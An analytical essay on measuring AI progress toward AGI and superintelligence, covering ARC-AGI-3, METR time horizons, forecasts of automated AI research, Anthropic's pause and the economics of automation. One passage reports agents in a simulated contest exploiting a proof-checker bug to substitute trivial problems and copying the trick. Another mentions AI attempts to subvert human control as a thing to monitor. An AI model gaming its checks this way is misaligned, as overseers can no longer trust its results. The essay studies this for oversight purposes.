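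Whether to judge a model by its mean score across abilities or by its minimum probably depends on the purpose. The mean is a reasonable guide to how much help people can get from a model when they choose what to give it, while the minimum is a better guide to whether the model could take over a whole job. For example, a doctor who forgot every patient overnight could still pass the medical exams and give a colleague a very useful second opinion on a scan, but couldn't run a clinic.

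### Learning a new skill from little experience

AlphaGo would have needed retraining to play even a modest variation on Go. A general system should learn the new rules as it plays. ARC-AGI-3 measures this ability by scoring test takers on how few actions they need to master an unfamiliar environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

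That gap lasted about six months. On 3 September OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On a second setup it scored 99.9%. It also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. By this measure, a machine now learns some new skills faster than people, the ability Chollet thought earlier AI most lacked.

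Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who was involved in the early AGI community, would not consider this enough. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn and reason much better. Astra learns a new game in a few actions, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Bach includes that training when judging how efficiently a system learns, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions inside the game.

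A high score can also come from a system that isn't general. The foundation runs a separate contest for programs that work offline, and its results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%. This is about ten points above Astra's September score on the standard setup, though the two may not have faced the same puzzles. The winning entry would not be used for unrelated work such as drafting a contract. The foundation cautions that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI.

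### Memory that lasts across tasks

A language model can draw on the vast amount of knowledge it keeps from training and on the text of the current conversation. Developers normally stop changing a model's internal settings once training ends, so whatever it works out in one conversation is unavailable in later ones unless someone saves it and feeds it back in.

In late 2026, developers work around this by letting an agent write notes to itself. The software around the model, often called a harness, can also keep the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and summarise old material when it no longer fits, which is called compaction. These techniques have a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent that forgets why it tried something has to try it again.

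| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. By September the standard setup let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The higher Astra scores came from what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, a setup that preserves the reasoning itself.

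Constantin (2026) takes the sceptical view in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize also has a practical reason for its standard setup, since results are hard to compare if each company uses its own harness. OpenAI replies that a benchmark never measures a model alone. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like calling someone more intelligent because they now have a calculator.

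Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as companies report the settings and the cost. This seems right, because the adapter gives Astra no information about the games, and the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The higher score is therefore probably the fairer estimate of what Astra can do, while the standard score is better for comparing companies. The choice of setup can change which model is ahead. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra.

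Cotra wrote in January 2026 that agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they beat human experts at one-off tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the notes they keep preserve facts better than skill, and a person gains both in six months on a job.

### Long independent work

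A chess engine finishes its task when it picks a move. Longer tasks are difficult in a different way, because each step depends on earlier ones and an unnoticed mistake can spoil everything after it. The usual measure of the ability to complete long tasks is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

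*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

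The result measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Doing many short tasks also does not count as doing a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) therefore uses new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

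The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon measured for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

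Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive, because all of it has been above 30 minutes.

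The bigger limitation is that METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The November update also included some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But models are improving at judgement tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above the bar at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

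### How the horizon shrinks when the work must be reliable

Reliability is the one ability where narrow systems often had the advantage. A calculator, for example, rarely gets a sum wrong. General-purpose models can do far more but fail more often, so the length of task they can handle depends heavily on how much failure a user will accept.

Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, shows how large the effect can be. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's curve has the form

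p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, T is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Putting in the two published figures gives b ≈ 0.58, and the same curve then gives horizons for stricter standards.

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
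| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The seven-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. But it is clear enough that the horizon shortens as the required success rate rises, which is why Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Marcus accepts that the models have become very good at coding, but objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with the technology.

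In the graph's defence, the stricter horizons are growing at a similar rate. Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 80% reliability on a task about a year after reaching 50%. This suggests that requiring high reliability delays models more than it stops them, at least for tasks of this kind and if the trend holds.

Whether a model's failures are random also matters, because retrying helps only on tasks the model sometimes completes. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and found that the model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

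More recent models still show some of this inconsistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions that require finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, and that the model answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. If every question had been equally hard, the model would have had about a 91% chance of success on each attempt. More likely, it is reliable on most of the questions and poor on some others.

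Time horizons are also shorter when the tasks come from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

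In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the famous graphs are badly misleading. At 80% success, Naam puts the real-world horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, at 16 minutes for OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used as the baseline. METR's times are for capable people who are new to a project, like a freelance contractor in the first week. Someone who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster, which would cut METR's 27 hours to 2.7. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks in that range, so the choice of baseline could explain most of the difference at 50% reliability.

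At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, so even the full tenfold correction leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The most likely reason is that real tasks are vaguer and harder to check. Calling METR's charts "wrong" still seems too strong, since METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. The charts measure progress on tidy technical tasks well, but they are a poor guide to how much of an office's work an agent could do.

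### Knowing one's own limits

An unreliable system is much more useful if it can flag the work that is likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports and makes a serious mistake in 20 of them. If it flags those 20, a person only has to check 20 reports. Otherwise, the person has to check all 100 and may save little time.

Some narrow systems could identify uncertain answers within their own field. AlphaFold, for example, marks the parts of a protein structure where its prediction is less certain. But these systems could not detect when a problem lay outside their field.

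Researchers judge this ability partly by calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Models can be overconfident or underconfident. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that when Fable 5.2 guesses who wrote a text and states a confidence of 25% or more, it is right 87% of the time. It is therefore far too underconfident, at least on this task.

Agents doing long jobs are more often overconfident than too cautious. At OpenAI, work that looked complete could contain mistakes that needed substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Too much caution wastes some good answers, but overconfidence requires close human supervision, which removes much of the benefit of letting an agent work independently. The ability to judge the reliability of its own work is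 probably the least measured of the six.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

The release of GPT-6 Astra started a public argument about these questions of measurement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "AGI has arrived." A week after the release, AGI Society, the research organisation behind the field's main conference, replied with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

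There are many such proposals, and none is generally accepted. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines would have to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. The coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In response to Huang, Marcus pointed to ten very different tasks chosen with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A system would have to complete at least eight of them. Astra had never been tested directly on several of the abilities in these proposals.

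The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but few human experts in mathematics would find operating a computer harder than solving FrontierMath's hardest problems.

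The AGI Society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. Days after the claims, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it.

There is a reasonable case that Brockman and Huang were right. If generality alone is the standard, as Agüera y Arcas holds, AGI arrived years ago. Newer models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly. Astra did extremely well on a test of learning new skills, the ability sceptics had long said language models lacked.

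Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it still had no creative spark. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, since a machine that matched a person at everything would also do nothing that person couldn't. The complaint about creativity is harder to dismiss or to test.

The models that followed in November did not settle the matter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, so this setup can't measure further progress. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI at work, described Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", which is a fair description of a system that scores well on average but poorly on its weakest capability.

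The case that AGI has not been reached is strongest under OpenAI's definition, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In October, the company's own agents were completing fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour internal research tasks. But AI research is unusually hard, so an agent could fail at much of it and still outperform people at most other jobs.

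But OpenAI had not published evidence that its models outperform professionals, either. It gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the older model by 6.2 points on a new version of the test, with projects from consulting, finance and design. That improvement doesn't show that either model outperforms the people who do those jobs.

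## What moves AI from one stage to the next

AI has moved up the scales largely because developers have spent more money and used better chips and algorithms each year. These inputs have grown at fairly steady rates for a decade, so forecasters can extrapolate them with some confidence. It is much harder to predict what happens once AI does a large part of the research.

### Computing power, money and algorithms

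Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computing, a company's chips do the work of three times as many. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly rates:

- Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade.
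- Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year.

These effects multiply, so effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at the rounded rate would multiply it by ten billion. The result is sensitive to the figure for algorithms. Using 6 instead of 3, another estimate they cite, would double the yearly factor to 22.5.

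Growth in spending is the easiest of the three trends to doubt, since no industry can multiply its budget by 2.5 every year for long. Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would together divide the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative figure of 4, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 billion / 4^n after n years.

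| Years from now | Cost of the same job |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 6 | About $250,000 |
| 8 | About $15,000 |
| 10 | Just under $1,000 |

The prices that companies charge for AI models that reach a given benchmark score have fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, though price competition accounts for some of that.

Cheaper computing lets many more people use what the best system could already do, but it does not by itself produce a system at a higher stage. Genewein and colleagues expect it to turn today's AI abilities into a commodity even if the best systems stop improving. The savings could be smaller where users need the newest models. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders would both spend more as prices fell.

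It is unclear how much more capable AI becomes when effective compute grows tenfold in a year. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, AI makes one such gain a year and progress is steady. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

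### Four pathways beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. AI could follow all four at once, and progress on one could speed up the others. The researchers list seven frictions for the transition as a whole, though several apply mainly to a single pathway.

Scaling means continuing to enlarge models, training data and computing power. It is the only pathway with enough history to fit a forecasting model. Individual systems might not need to become more intelligent for scaling to reach superintelligence, since it would be hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, are collectively a superintelligence. Developers may run out of new high-quality text later this decade. Training carelessly on AI-generated text can make models worse,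 but a model can also use extra computing to improve its answers and then learn from the improved versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a similar way. The supply of money, energy and chips is probably the harder limit, because all three would have to grow by several more orders of magnitude.

A new paradigm would replace the current method, in which developers train a large neural network mainly on human data and then freeze it. Many researchers think this method will not reach AGI without additions such as continual learning. If those additions are not enough, progress will depend on a breakthrough, and nobody can plan when one will happen.

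One possible reason they might not be enough is what Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier. He argues that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones, so a model that had read only texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The Navier–Stokes proof OpenAI announced in September suggests that recombining existing concepts can solve very hard problems in mathematics. But it doesn't refute Lerchner's argument, which is about forming concepts from raw observations of the physical world.

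Agents could also become superintelligent as a group, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But human groups gain a lot from combining different specialities, and it is unclear how much near-identical models would gain from working together, beyond doing more work in parallel.

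Groups of agents are also hard to evaluate. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. Recursive improvement makes this problem worse, because developers who cannot tell a better model from one that only scores better may select for models that cheat.

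In recursive improvement, AI helps build better AI, which can then help even more. The AI might write better code, produce better training data or divide the work among more specialized agents. The typical obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within weeks by installing more chips, or within hours by taking chips from other work.

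Deliberate slowdown, through regulation or in response to an accident, could affect every pathway. Economic and military competition between countries pushes the other way.

### When AI research feeds on itself

A simple model shows what recursive improvement needs in order to accelerate. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the effort that goes into research. The yearly growth rate of A, leaving out constants, is

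g = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It may be below 1, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

While people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. Once AI does it, better software supplies more and better researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

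g = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth stays exponential at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research. The table uses invented values and assumes the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
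| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the top row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. That cannot happen in a finite world, so some other limit would slow growth first, and growth would probably follow an S-shaped curve. The important question is how far AI would advance before growth levelled off.

The history of chips allows a rough estimate of the two exponents. Chips kept improving by a factor of about 1.5 a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the additional effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. Forty years at that rate multiply A by about 11 million. Setting 18^λ equal to (11 million)^β makes λ between five and six times β, so chip research would easily pass the test. The calculation probably overstates the case for acceleration, because it counts researchers but not the increasingly expensive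 factories and equipment they used. AI software may also behave differently, and Genewein and colleagues point out that self-improving AI has no precedent from which to estimate its course.

Sceptics object that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need scarce computing power. Even very fast AI systems doing research would have to run larger and larger experiments, wait for the results, and compete with those experiments for chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, accept that this bottleneck could reduce the acceleration but still think some speed-up is plausible.

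The objection is easy to add to the model. Suppose effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If thinking grows in proportion to A while the capacity for experiments stays fixed, R grows only as the square root of A, and growth accelerates only if half of λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, research would accelerate without the bottleneck and slow down with it.

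People who expect a fast transition can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them well, and that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power. This argument is good if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, but much weaker if researchers have to test each idea at full scale.

Current estimates measure how much AI speeds up research rather than λ and β. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Overall progress has accelerated much less. METR studied the company from the inside and estimated that it was advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the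 acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI itself multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which fits 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Code output rose eightfold while progress rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that writing code was not the main constraint, as the sceptics' objection would predict. Still, 1.7 is a bigger effect than it sounds, because if λ were 0.5, research effort would have to nearly triple to raise the pace that much.

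### From automated coding to superintelligence

Lifland and the other authors of that update belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027. The group describes the path to superintelligence through a series of milestones:

1. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give this definition.
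2. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
3. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.
4. Superintelligence comes last.

Automated Coder and SAR are both close to what Cotra calls parity, because they compare AI alone with people alone. To advance from coder to researcher, an AI mainly needs research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments are worth running.

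After trying several methods, all the forecasters in the update predicted on 10 November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
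| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-times estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives an earlier date than the simple trends partly because it includes feedback from further automation. Its forecast moves later if the speed-up had already reached 1.2 times in May 2026, because that would mean it has risen more slowly since then.

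The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate influenced the group more than any other source, but it covers only one company and has a wide range. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the estimate is about well-specified tasks, on which models do best. The group's own model also failed a recent test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November, and the group doesn't yet know why it was wrong.

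The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts a long way in both directions. AI 2027 was built around automated coding and superintelligence arriving in 2027. At the end of 2025, the group pushed automated coding back to the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Such swings are hard to avoid when growth feeds on itself, because a small change in the estimated acceleration can move a date by years.

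In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that the new evidence points to an earlier date but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. His caution seems reasonable, since the results come from a single company. Even so, his view is much closer to the group's than either is to the view that the transition will take decades.

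### How to tell gradual from sudden movement

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on that wider disagreement in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants still broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible and that people should prepare for it.

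Toner and colleagues doubted that more data on automation would settle the argument, because each group interprets the data using its own assumptions about how research works. Suppose a company announces that AI now does 95% of its research tasks. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will see only 5% left to automate, while a sceptic will suspect that the remaining 5% limits the pace of research. Both groups expect AI to reach 95%, so the announcement gives neither much reason to change its mind.

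A better test is whether the speed-up keeps growing. A useful new tool can raise the pace of research once, after which progress continues at the new rate. Under a strong feedback loop, each doubling of software quality would take less time than the one before, even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips. Companies are hiring and buying chips very quickly, so analysts have to separate those contributions from AI's. METR attempted this with its 80% figure, but that was only a guess.

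Progress that is gradual inside a company could also look sudden from outside. Developers often use new models for their own research before they release them. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators that would make such a change easier to see. Some test ability, for example by comparing how people and models perform on AI research tasks. Others record what companies do: how their researchers spend their time, how many researchers they have, how they divide their computing power among uses, and what share of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff. A third group covers oversight, including how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert human control.

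Records of money, staff and computing power are probably the most useful evidence about speed, since they show whether AI is replacing the human part of R. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI chooses research ideas. Staff surveys can mislead because people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. One study that Toner and colleagues cite found that AI had slowed some software developers down.

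No single indicator is enough to show that AI research is being automated. A fall in the number of researchers, for example, could mean that AI had replaced them or that the company was short of money. If computing power for research also rose sharply and progress sped up, the fall would be strong evidence of automation. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

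### What a deliberate pause changes

A pause can limit the inputs to AI development or interrupt the feedback between one model and the next. Anthropic has tried a mild version of each. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to WPXI, Amodei wanted time to strengthen security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved staff from improving capabilities to safety work.

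The delay will probably hold back AI as a whole by less than six weeks. Other companies are still training models, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which offsets part of the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. The supply of chips also keeps growing. At the growth rates for hardware and spending that Genewein and colleagues use, a company would have about 16% more computing power after six weeks, so the postponed training run could be larger.

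Anthropic's other measure delays the feedback from one model to the next. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into more capable models, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The wait matters more as research speeds up. A 14-day wait adds at most about 12% to the time if each generation of models takes four months, but could add nearly half if each takes one month. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four generations a year could each help to build the next, however capable they were.

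Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. The company chose the original date, decides when its safety work is good enough, and draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. In its share filing of 26 October, it had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, well before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. These objections are a good argument for giving outside evaluators access to the records if such rules become law. They don't show that the delay is fictitious, and a false statement in a share filing would carry legal risk.

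A deeper disagreement is over how long a slowdown should last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports pacing but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development.

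The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow China somewhat too, and the United States would probably lose only part of its lead. Competition with China is thus a fairly weak objection to a delay of a few months, but a much stronger one to the many years that Lifland considers necessary. For this reason, he wants the United States to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China.

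## Why growth and wages respond differently to partial and full automation

As AI moves up the scales, machines can do more of the economy's work, but output and wages don't simply follow the share they do. Automating the first half of an economy's tasks may raise output modestly and push wages up, while automating the last few could raise output enormously and push wages down. Both results come from how much the tasks depend on each other.

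### How weak links limit output

The invented accountant's 40-hour week is made up of four tasks, and every tax return needs all four. If free software takes over the 16 hours of data entry, she has 40 hours for work that used to take 24, so she can finish 40/24 = 1.67 times as many returns as before. If the software also takes over the 12 hours of applying the rules, she can finish 3.3 times her original number, and if it takes over the 8 hours of talking to clients too, ten times. Automating those last 8 hours triples her output, while automating the first 16 raises it by only two-thirds. Checking and signing, which took the other 4 hours, is now the weak link, a necessary task that software does not do and that limits the output of the whole process.

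Economists extend this idea to a whole economy with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i people or machines do, and αᵢ is the importance of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as the accountant does. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as the amount of that task grows without limit. The terms for scarce tasks remain and keep total output finite.

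Suppose that tasks making up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited. Their terms drop out of the sum, which multiplies output by (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) even if nobody changes jobs. The people and equipment that used to do those tasks can also move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s). Together the two effects multiply output by

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.3, but nobody moves |
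|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 7.2 times |

In the σ = 0 column, automating the first 90% multiplies output by ten, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again. Each further cut of the same size in the remaining share has a larger effect than the one before, and at 100% the formula sets no limit on output.

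The last column matters because well-known estimates use it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates the effect of machines becoming infinitely productive at certain tasks while everything else stays the same. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5 and less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third of the economy, and automating all of it would add a little under a fifth to output at σ = 0.3.

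Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which replacing half of the economy's inputs raises output by 19%. The same formula gives that figure when σ = 0.2.

These gains look tiny partly because we assume the displaced workers do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, automating that third of the economy would raise output by nearly 80%. The smaller number is reasonable for the first year or two. Over a decade, many people would find other work, though probably not all, and some may be less productive in their new jobs, such as an office worker who becomes an electrician.

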